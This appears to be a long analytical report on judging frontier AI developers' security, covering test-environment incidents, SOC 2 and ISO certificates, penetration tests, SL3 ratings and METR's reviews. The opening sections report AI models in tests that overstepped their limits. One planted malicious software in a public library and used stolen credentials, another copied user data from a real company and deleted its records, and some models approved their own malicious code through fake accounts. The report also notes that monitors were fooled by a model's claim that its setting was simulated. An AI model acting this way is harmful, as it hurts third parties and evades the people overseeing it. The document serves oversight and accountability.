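The full search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. This was a serious effort, but Claude is not an ideal reviewer of its own transcripts. In a separate check, some of Anthropic's new monitors missed the worst of the four cases because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

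In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 placed malicious software in a public software library that programmers around the world install from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

Anthropic has changed its explanation since July. It first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to have believed everything was simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It says it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. An assessor should expect a company's first account of an incident to be incomplete, and check for later versions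 before quoting it.

The operational side of the incidents is enough for judging security. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, whatever the models' tendencies. In its August statement, Anthropic called the incidents a failure of operational security and said it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Nobody had adequately checked that this layer was in place.

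The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained on 2 September about what Anthropic had told Congress. He said the company had not released its logs, had not said whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before the review began on 23 July, and had not explained which internal systems a compromised model could reach. That last explanation would help someone assess the security of the weights, and Anthropic could give it to an auditor in confidence if publishing it would help attackers.

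### When the tester is the weak point

All four of Anthropic's incidents, and Meta's, happened in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had inadvertently given Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model had then exploited a security flaw. According to The News, Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular added that the model had not broken out of a sandbox or done anything sophisticated.

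One supplier's mistake caused incidents at two competing developers. Five cases that share a cause are weaker evidence about the developers than five separate failures would be. The mistake also matters to anyone choosing an assessor, since Irregular's business is testing the security of AI systems.

Meta has disclosed less than the other two developers. Fortune says the news site The Information first reported the case on 6 August and Meta then confirmed it. In a letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August. Meta deserves more credit for coming forward if it disclosed the case before the press reported it. The senator also asked how Meta decides when to reduce a model's safeguards for testing, a question that applies to every developer that reduces them.

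Anthropic argues that its internal security did not contribute to its incidents, because the internet connection was open in someone else's environment. The argument is fair but incomplete. Nobody broke into Anthropic, and the incidents are not evidence that a thief could copy its weights. But Anthropic chose the tester, gave it models with reduced safeguards and did not adequately monitor what happened. The contractors' key was a similar failure only months earlier. A developer that secures its own network but doesn't know what its suppliers are doing with its models has a security problem, and RAND listed suppliers among the routes an attacker could use. Anthropic has since set conditions for outside testers of models with reduced safeguards.

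The UK AI Security Institute's case had a different cause. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access but did not effectively limit what they could do online. It ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 with its usual safeguards off. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, using a second fake account to approve the change. The institute reported the case on 4 August, a week after the last run, which is slow for stopping harm but far faster than the months Anthropic took.

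### What silence about theft is worth

A developer can truthfully say that it knows of no theft of its model weights. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a theft is to be discovered. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the chance of a theft in a given year is 10 per cent, and that the developer would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting and disclosing one if it happened. The year passes without an announcement.

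- Theft, but no announcement: 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07
- No theft, so no announcement: 0.90
- Chance of a theft, given silence: 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.90) = 0.072, or about 7 per cent

A year with no announced theft lowers the estimated chance that one occurred that year only from 10 per cent to about 7. Over five such years, if each year is independent, the chance of at least one unannounced theft is about 31 per cent.

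The result depends heavily on the second number. All the figures here are hypothetical too:

| Chance that a theft would be detected and disclosed | Chance that a theft happened, after a year of silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Detection and disclosure are separate steps, so the 30 per cent might be the product of a 60 per cent chance that the developer notices a theft and a 50 per cent chance that it then tells the public. An auditor who reads the full internal incident log does not depend on the developer's willingness to publish. If the log records no theft, the third row of the table applies, and the estimate falls to 4.3 per cent. Lowering it much further requires the developer to improve its detection and the auditor to test it.

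The public record gives some reason to keep the detection figure low. A tip exposed the contractors, and a competitor's announcement led to Anthropic's review. In another case at Anthropic, an employee's AI agents were running unmonitored on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company noticed only because one of them deleted many other jobs. Theft would be harder to notice, because a thief can copy a file without deleting anything and has good reason to avoid attention.

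Public incidents may understate how quickly developers would notice a theft of their model weights. Companies rarely publish attacks that they stop within minutes, so the public cases overrepresent those caught late. Developers also probably watch the systems that hold their weights more closely than their test environments, and a bandwidth cap gives them more time to notice a theft. However, a state that has planned the theft for a year may know about the cap, and the most skilled thieves are the least likely to appear in any record.

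### Why the most open developer can look worst

Anthropic appears in more of these cases than any other company. It may have weaker security than its rivals, or it may look harder and publish more. The count of incidents alone can't distinguish between these explanations, as two invented developers show:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents the company found | 8 | 10 |
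| Incidents it published | 8 | 2 |

A is four times better than B, but newspaper readers would conclude that it is four times worse. B could improve its reputation further by looking less carefully for incidents.

The fourth Anthropic incident is a similar case. It came to light because the company was preparing to give METR its transcripts, so a developer that had refused outside investigation might have continued to report only three. Casar's questions also went to a company that had searched its records and announced what it found, whereas a developer that never searched would have had no findings to explain.

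Disclosed incidents should still carry weight. Anthropic's models deleted a stranger's records, and the company's candour afterwards doesn't make that failure less serious. The company also did not start its search on its own initiative. An assessor can judge the failure and the candour separately and record both.

Three facts about a developer's record are harder to distort than the total number of incidents. The first is the share of incidents that the developer's own monitoring caught before anyone else reported them. The second is the time from the start of an incident to its discovery, which should fall each year if detection is improving. The third is whether a cause returns after the company says it has fixed it. For example, OpenAI's agents regained internet access by a different route a day after testing resumed.

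None of the summer's cases involved Google DeepMind or xAI. That may be because they sealed their test environments properly, or because they haven't searched their old transcripts. The way to find out is to ask each company how many past test runs it has reviewed, how far back the review went, who did it, and what they found.

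## What certificates and penetration tests show

A customer who asks a developer about its security usually receives a SOC 2 report, one or two ISO certificates and perhaps the summary of a penetration test. An outside body has checked something in each case, so these documents deserve more trust than the developer's own statements about the same points. But accountants and standards bodies designed them for buyers of business software, so they address customers' concerns much better than the public's.

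### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC 2 is an attestation report, defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. It does not result in a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, so the phrase "SOC 2 certified" is imprecise.

Most SOC 2 reports are confidential, but METR has published its own, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), which covers the platform on which it tests AI models. METR's security also matters to AI developers because METR holds their secrets, including the existence of unreleased models.

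Management begins the process by writing a description of the system and setting its boundary. METR included its production platform and left out developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. At a frontier developer, the same decision determines whether the auditor looks at the research clusters, the groups of computers staff use to train and study models.

Management then chooses the criteria. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional, and METR chose security alone. Management also writes the controls meant to meet the criteria. METR's include background checks on new employees, quarterly reviews of who has access, and a three-day limit for closing the accounts of employees who leave. The criteria are general enough that another company could set very different limits. Three days may be fine for a group of about 30 people,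 but a researcher leaving a frontier developer could copy the weights in that time. The auditor could still correctly report that the company closed every account within its limit.

Management also hires and pays the auditor. In a Type II examination, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. To test the rule on leavers, the auditor picks some people from the list of those who left and compares each leaving date with the date the account was closed. For software changes, the auditor picks a sample and checks whether a second person approved each one. If a control failed in the sample, the report lists an exception, usually with management's reply.

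A Type I examination does not test controls over time. METR's auditor assessed the design of the controls as they stood on 1 August 2025 and signed the opinion four and a half months later. The auditor concluded that the controls would meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively and if Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, met its own responsibilities.

The auditor did not examine Amazon. METR assumes in its description that Amazon guards the data centres and destroys old equipment, and it reads Amazon's SOC 2 report once a year. A buyer who wants assurance about the data centres has to read that report too. The same gap could be large at a developer such as Anthropic, whose models run on three other companies' clouds.

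Many reports also list controls left to customers, such as guarding their API keys. METR's management says in its description that the platform doesn't depend on any such controls.

The auditor's opinion follows a formula, and its two important phrases are "in all material respects" and "reasonable assurance". Auditors who find several exceptions can still give a clean opinion if they decide that other controls made up for them, so someone who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions.

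### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor picks 25 leavers at random and finds that the company closed all 25 accounts on time. If the company actually fails for a share p of its leavers, the chance of drawing a clean sample is (1 − p)²⁵. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence comes from setting that chance to 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05
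- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113, or about 11 per cent

If 400 people left during the year, more than 40 of their accounts could have stayed open too long. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Sample | Failures found | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 18% |
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Rare failures are harder to catch. If only two of the 400 leavers kept their access, a random sample of 25 would have about a 12 per cent chance of including either of them. Missing both would hardly matter to a customer worried about general sloppiness, but it could matter a great deal if one of them was a researcher with access to model weights.

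The arithmetic also works only if the auditor draws from a complete list, because a server missing from the company's inventory can't be sampled.

Auditors don't need to sample controls that software applies the same way every time. If one test login requires a hardware key, an auditor can reasonably conclude that every login under that setting does too. This is better evidence than a sample of 25 human decisions, provided that the setting applies everywhere. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons ran on its main services, but a different setting kept them off for its contractors' platforms, so a single test on the main service would have missed the problem.

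### ISO certificates and government authorisation

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the procedures a company uses to identify its risks, choose controls and check those controls. An auditor from a certification body decides whether the company conforms to the standard. The public result is a short certificate. For example, the one Bureau Veritas (2026) issued to IBM names IBM Cloud Infrastructure as the certified organisation and is valid for about three years, provided the management system keeps working satisfactorily.

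A buyer learns less from such a certificate than from a SOC 2 report, because the certificate doesn't describe the auditor's tests or the problems found. A buyer can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the standard's controls and explains which it applies. Certificates are, however, easy to verify. Schellman, which has certified Anthropic, offers a directory for checking its clients' status, according to its *ISO business policy*.

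ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to managing AI. Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating AI risks. However, Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate while protecting their model weights very differently.

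The US government authorises cloud services for its own use through its FedRAMP programme. The programme's Low, Moderate and High levels depend on how much harm a breach of the government's data would do. FedScoop reported that xAI would have to meet more than 400 security controls to reach High. The government sets these requirements, so a company can't pick a convenient set as it can in a SOC 2 examination.

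FedRAMP has two types of certification, Rev5 and the newer 20x. OpenAI received its Moderate authorisation through 20x in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes 20x as relying on automated validation and continuing visibility into how a service operates. If this works as intended, the evidence is more current than a yearly sample.

FedRAMP is the most demanding of these schemes, but its "High" level describes the sensitivity of the data and doesn't correspond to a RAND level. FedRAMP also doesn't apply to models. Anthropic explains in its guidance for public-sector customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that an AI model is a software component that runs inside one.

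### What the developers hold, and for which products

The table gives the position that each company's public pages, or press reports, support for 2026.

| Developer | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for commercial products | Yes, for commercial products | Yes | High for Claude for Government; none for Claude Enterprise |
| OpenAI | Yes, for business products and the API | Yes, for the API and most business products | Yes, for consumer and business products and models | Moderate for government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API |
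| Google | Yes, for many services, including the Gemini app | Yes, for many services, including the Gemini app | Yes, for Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app | High for the Gemini app and Generative AI on Vertex AI |
| xAI | Says that it complies | None stated in its public security FAQ | None stated in its public security FAQ | Seeking High |

OpenAI and Google are the easiest to check because they publish compliance lists by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists eight business products and two government ones. Google Cloud published a much longer table on 16 July, with a row for each service and a column for each certificate or report. Google's FedRAMP High authorisations appear in ExecutiveBiz's *Google Achieves FedRAMP High Authorization for Vertex AI Search, Generative AI*.

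Anthropic lists the certificates for its commercial products on a help page, without stating their scope, and directs customers to its trust portal for the documents. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its documentation, gives the least detail. SpaceXSI's *Security* states that the company is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant and offers more information to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. FedScoop reports that the Department of Agriculture is sponsoring the company's FedRAMP application, but an application does not show that the company meets FedRAMP's requirements.

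Some badges involve no outside check. OpenAI writes in *Security & privacy* that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its business services, but the badge on the same page is labelled "Level One Self-Assessment". xAI's entry for Grok, in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), is also a self-assessment, made up of the company's yes-or-no answers to a questionnaire.

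None of the four companies' public lists mentions a research cluster or a store of model weights. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate comes closest because it covers the company's models. But ISO 42001 concerns how a company manages AI, and an auditor can confirm that a company meets the standard without testing whether an employee could copy a model.

The controls an auditor tests on an API's servers also help protect a copy of the model weights, because the API can't answer questions without one on or near those servers. The same is true of the models inside a FedRAMP High environment. But other copies exist, and a thief would choose the least protected one. Anthropic updates Claude for Government with its latest commercial models, so the same models also run outside the FedRAMP High environment.

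Security failures can fall outside the scope of a SOC 2 report. OpenAI's latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. In the last five weeks of that period, OpenAI's staff missed two warnings about AI agents in its test systems. The agents broke into Hugging Face less than two weeks after the period ended. The report could be accurate about ChatGPT Enterprise and the API without mentioning any of this.

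A second problem is that customers had to wait about a year for evidence newer than the previous report, which covered the period up to 30 June 2025. OpenAI then moved from six-month to twelve-month periods, though it left no gap between the two reports' coverage.

SOC 2 lets developers draw a wider boundary. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* notes that an examination can cover an entire company, a division, a function or a particular type of information. A developer could commission one covering every system that holds weights. A large customer or a regulator could reasonably ask why it hasn't, or ask to read the confidential system description to check whether it has.

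### Penetration tests and bug bounties

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report how far they got. This gives evidence of whether controls withstand an attack, which the other documents mostly lack. A control can fully meet its written rule and still fail against someone who tries to get round it. Customers rarely see the full report. They usually get a letter of a page or two with the testing firm's name, the dates, the systems tested, the number of serious flaws and whether the company has fixed them.

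The first thing to check is which systems a certificate or test report covers. Google's table shows that its penetration-testing report covers the Gemini app but not Generative AI on Vertex AI, though Google may have tested that service separately. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* is vaguer. It refers to regular "red team and adversarial assessments" of OpenAI's infrastructure by independent third parties, a phrase that doesn't specify who attacked which systems or whether they succeeded.

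Time limits matter just as much. A commercial test might plausibly involve two testers working for two weeks, or four person-weeks. RAND's OC3 attacker has ten professionals for several months, which is 130 person-weeks if "several" means three. An OC4 operation, with 100 specialists for a year, has 5,200. A company can narrow the gap by giving the testers its code, designs and some staff credentials, as RAND asks at SL3, because real attackers spend much of their effort getting these. But the usual rules forbid testers to bribe employees or break into suppliers, so even a much longer test would leave out those attacks.

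The company also decides which letter to send. If it commissioned four separate tests a year, and each had an even chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would find none would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. A buyer should ask for a list of all tests from the past two years before asking for any results. A letter reporting 12 serious flaws with repair dates may be better evidence than one reporting none, because it shows that the testers reached something worth attacking.

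A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. OpenAI runs one through Bugcrowd, with larger rewards for more severe flaws and a promise of legal protection for good-faith testing. The programme has no end date and draws on many more people than any single penetration test. However, outsiders can attack only what they can reach, so they focus mostly on public websites and do little testing of internal research networks. Someone who finds a valuable zero-day may also earn more by selling it to a government. The number of payouts is hard to interpret, since a high number could mean weak software or a generous programme.

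The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends penetration tests and, where appropriate, bug bounties. It also recommends compromise assessments, in which reviewers look for signs that an intruder is already inside. Buyers hear about these assessments less often, but for anyone worried that a state has quietly stolen a model, an assessment report is more relevant to request than a penetration test report.

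### When certification fails

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations, of producing false evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply signed them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates. It also reports that several clients have announced moves to other platforms. In the accounting commentary *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver found the accusations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

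Delve's explanation accounts for some kinds of similarity. Honest reports share a lot of standard text, and METR's refers to controls "throughout the period August 1, 2025", a single day, which looks like a harmless leftover from a Type II template. But templates would not explain conclusions written before the auditor had done any work. The audit firms' working papers, with dates and authors, could show whether that happened.

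Software that gathers evidence automatically is common and isn't suspect in itself. METR, for example, uses a compliance platform called Vanta. The danger comes when the company that prepares the evidence also controls how it is judged. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if the certifications they relied on are flawed.

The clients Inc. names are young software companies, so the case is relevant to the largest developers' suppliers but isn't direct evidence about the developers' own reports. A developer with hundreds of small vendors can't inspect them all and will often accept a SOC 2 report instead. If some of those reports are worthless, the developer is using suppliers that nobody checked. Both OpenAI's customer data and Anthropic's restricted models have already leaked through suppliers.

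Fraud is probably a smaller problem than genuine certificates held by companies with serious failures. After Target's 2013 breach, its chief executive said the retailer had passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013, weeks before thieves began stealing card data. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, four months before the long gap in its contractors' filters began. The certificate may have been properly issued, because certifying a system for managing risk doesn't involve checking every filter. But a buyer would have been wrong to take it as proof that Anthropic's safeguards were running everywhere.

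### What certificates are good for

These documents still have some value. The State of AI contrasts SOC 2 with AI developers' safety claims, which rest on the developers' own criteria and figures. In a SOC 2 examination, an outside body sets the criteria, a licensed firm does the work, and other accountants review that firm. The buyer gets a report with a stated scope and any exceptions. Despite its gaps, this process gives the buyer more information and outside checking than a reader gets from Anthropic's ten controls.

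Annual audits also force a company to keep track of who works there, what they can reach and who approved each change. Many intrusions begin with lapses in this kind of routine work, such as a password left in public code. Some of these habits also protect research systems that the audit report doesn't cover, because employees use the same laptops and logins for those systems as for the audited ones.

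These reports also save everyone money, because one examination can serve thousands of customers who would otherwise each send a questionnaire or an inspector. A bank comparing two AI services can learn much of what it needs to know from the reports, including how each company encrypts customer data and handles access to it. OpenAI's report covers confidentiality and privacy as well as security, which suits that purpose.

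An assessor who requires SL3 or above learns more from a bad report than from a good one. A developer that can't close the accounts of departing staff on time will not stop a determined insider. Closing them on time meets a basic condition, but the assessor still has to find out who can access the weights.

### What to read first in a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report can run to a hundred pages or more, much of it standard text. These passages deserve attention first:

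1. **The boundaries of the system.** Look for research clusters, weight stores and internal models by name. If they are missing, treat the report as evidence about customer data only.
2. **The type and the dates.** Type I covers design on one day. For Type II, note how long ago the period ended. A "bridge letter" that covers the months since then is usually just the company's own word.
3. **The auditor's opinion.** Search for "except for" or "qualified", then look up the firm's licence and its latest peer review.
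4. **The tests and their results.** Read every exception and management's reply, and ask for the sample sizes if the report omits them.
5. **The criteria.** If management chose security alone, the auditor gave no opinion on confidentiality or privacy.
6. **The excluded suppliers.** They appear as "subservice organizations". Ask for the reports of any that hold weights or customer data.
7. **The controls left to the customer.** If the buyer doesn't carry these out, the auditor's conclusion may not hold for its own data.
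8. **Changes and incidents after the examination date.** Compare them with the public record, and ask about anything that is missing.

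## Comparing the outside reviews made so far

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not states. Unlike most certificates, such a rating addresses the public's question of whether a foreign government could steal a model. How far to trust this rating, or any other outside review, depends on how much internal information the reviewers saw, how independent they were, what they examined, whether they could publish their findings, and whether anyone repeats the review.

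### The reported SL3 ratings

According to Faisal, the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what a company needs against a capable state such as China. Mehta reports that Rosen also wants the US government more involved, because the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise.

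Many outlets carried the story, including Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), but they were retelling one newspaper report, so the number of headlines adds nothing to the evidence. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

It isn't clear who carried out the reviews. EconoTimes credits RAND only with the scale, but Anthropic, in its reply, named RAND as the reviewer. No RAND rating of either company appears to be public. RAND set out the scale in 2024 without grading named developers, and a later RAND report examines how the US government and developers can strengthen security across the industry. Outsiders therefore don't know when the reviewers did their work, which measures they found missing, or whether the companies answered their questions.

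The phrase "at or just below SL3" is also imprecise, since "just below" might reasonably describe a company that could stop criminal gangs but not a researcher with a grudge. EconoTimes points out that the rating applies to each company as a whole. A developer may, however, guard its newest model much better than an old one.

The ratings were more alarming because, in the same week, the US government disclosed that AI developers had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption standards. But RAND's 2024 scale covers only the protection of model weights, so the ratings don't measure how well the companies guard such discoveries.

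### Testing Anthropic's objection

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Only part of the finding depends on such access.

Outside reviewers can read a company's policies and risk reports, find out which cloud providers run its models, study its incidents and interview former staff. They can't count the copies of the weights, read the list of people who can access them, time the response to an alert or stage an attack on the internal network. attacksurfaceai based its estimate of roughly SL3 on public documents, and matched some of Anthropic's published controls to RAND's list. One of these controls, allowing only pre-approved programs to run, is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth fall short of SL4 because it enforces them in the network, while RAND asks for enforcement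 in hardware.

Outside reviewers can show that a company is below a security level much more easily than they can show that it has reached one. RAND's benchmarks are estimated minimums, so a single missing measure is good evidence that a company falls short, unless an equally strong measure replaces it. To confirm that a company has reached SL3, a reviewer would have to check every route to the weights.

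Anthropic has also conceded part of the finding, since its August risk report lists sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day attacks as out of scope. There is less evidence for OpenAI.

| Part of the finding | Support for it at Anthropic | Support for it at OpenAI | What inside access would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not reliably stop a state | The company's own admission | The reported ratings, Rosen, and Anthropic's guess about its rivals | Little for Anthropic; more for OpenAI |
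| Could not reliably stop a well-placed insider | The company's own admission | The reported ratings, Rosen, and a former employee's testimony from 2024 | The number of such insiders and what stands in their way |
| Might not stop a criminal gang | The reported ratings and Rosen | The reported ratings and Rosen | Most of the answer |

Anthropic's objection is therefore strong only for the last row. It doesn't change the main conclusion, that a state could probably steal the company's weights. A reviewer with access would not necessarily give a higher rating, either. Anthropic's staff did not know for almost a year that some of its filters were off, and a reviewer with access might find similar gaps in security. Anthropic could find out by giving RAND, or another reviewer both sides trust, the access it says was missing.

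### Estimates from people close to the developers

Some reviewers have learned about security at AI developers by talking to staff. In 2024 the firm Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. The Washington Times (2024) summarised Gladstone's verdict on some of the top developers' defences against espionage as "pitiful". Interviews can reveal facts that a company would never publish, but readers can't tell how many insiders described the same weakness or whether they had seen it themselves.

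Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a more specific estimate in a talk in May 2025. Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3. A few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, while some others were much further behind. Thiergart said this was a personal estimate and that none of this was public. Thiergart also mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would not meet RAND's SL3 benchmark.

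The Task Force had about 40 members from across the industry at the time, so Thiergart had better access to security staff than most commentators. But the Task Force also depends on the developers' cooperation, and Thiergart did not give a level for any named company. An assessor can use the estimate as a starting point for the industry, but not as a rating of any one developer.

If Thiergart's estimate and the ratings reported 18 months later are both accurate, the leading companies made surprisingly little progress in between. The earlier estimate may have been generous, or the later reviewers strict. The defences may also have improved while the attackers did too. RAND defines its attacker classes partly by money and people, and $1 million buys a criminal gang far more hacking ability now that AI models can find software flaws, so a developer may have to keep improving its defences just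 to stay at SL3.

Thiergart, attacksurfaceai, Rosen and the *Financial Times*' sources all put the leading developers near SL3, but they may be relying on the same documents and some of the same conversations. If so, a mistake in that shared evidence would affect all four, and their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four separate inspections would be.

### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on safety for the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. It relied on information available up to 3 June 2026, mostly public documents, and on a survey that five of the nine companies returned.

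Each expert graded the domains in their own field, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C). Meta got a D+ and xAI got an F.

None of the 37 indicators directly measures how well a company guards its weights. The institute says it can't assess investment in protecting weights because companies rarely disclose it, and that it looks instead at how companies assess cybersecurity-related risks from their models. The bug bounty indicator concerns flaws in how models behave. The closest match is probably "risk treatment", one of four indicators on safety frameworks. It covers containment, safeguards on released models and evidence that a model is safe.

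If an expert weighted all four indicators equally, and those three parts equally, containment would make up 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/3 of the overall grade, or about 1.4 per cent. Moving from the worst mark on containment to the best would then raise a company's score by only 0.06 points. The mark would also be based on what the company had written in its framework, whether or not the controls work.

The institute also "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and must assume that official reports are truthful. Anthropic's first place is therefore compatible with a rating below SL3. A company can also lose marks by not disclosing information, since the institute finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in an edition for which it did not return the survey, so missing information may explain some of the drop.

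The index does well on independence from the companies and on repetition. The institute chose experts without conflicts of interest, and the companies have no veto over the grades. This is the fourth edition, and 35 of its 37 indicators come from the third, so readers can follow changes in what companies publish and promise. But the institute has its own policy views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

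### METR's reviews with access

METR has seen much more of the developers' internal information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR examined whether AI agents inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, so it did not set out to test whether a spy could copy the weights.

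METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts could be published, METR wrote the public report. All four companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it but not block it. METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval.

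METR disclosed the compromises it made. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced some of these choices.

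Readers can take the overall conclusions as METR's own. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. But the report can't be used to rank the four companies. Readers also can't conclude anything about xAI from its absence, because the report would look the same whether a company was never invited or left halfway.

The second case shows how much a company can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work was equivalent to two and a half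 people working full time for 11 weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

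Readers of the assessment learn METR's conclusion and how confident METR was in it, but they can't weigh the evidence themselves. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

METR's record is therefore part of the evidence. Suppose a reviewer publishes a favourable conclusion about 90 per cent of sound safety cases and 30 per cent of unsound ones. A reader who began with even odds that a case is sound should be 75 per cent confident after a favourable conclusion, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the reviewer approves every case, the reader should stay at 50 per cent.

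In a review dated 8 May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how its own staff used the model was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. Anthropic had given the reviewers non-public material, which, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, included an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and five passages missing from the public version.

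Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up in the company's research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was more reassuring than the private version, though not false. Anthropic's published list of security controls also has redacted caveats, and a reviewer with the full text could check whether the public version of that list is more reassuring too.

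In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has also reviewed the same company's work several times. It had already seen both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A returning reviewer can check whether the company has fixed a problem, and a company that stops inviting a critical reviewer has to expect to be asked why. But each new invitation depends on the company, so even a reviewer that turns down money can still depend on a developer's goodwill. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google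 DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have provided access and free use of their models for its work.

### The reviews side by side

The table also includes METR and Redwood Research's study of OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Review | Access to internal information | Independence | Scope | Freedom to publish | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
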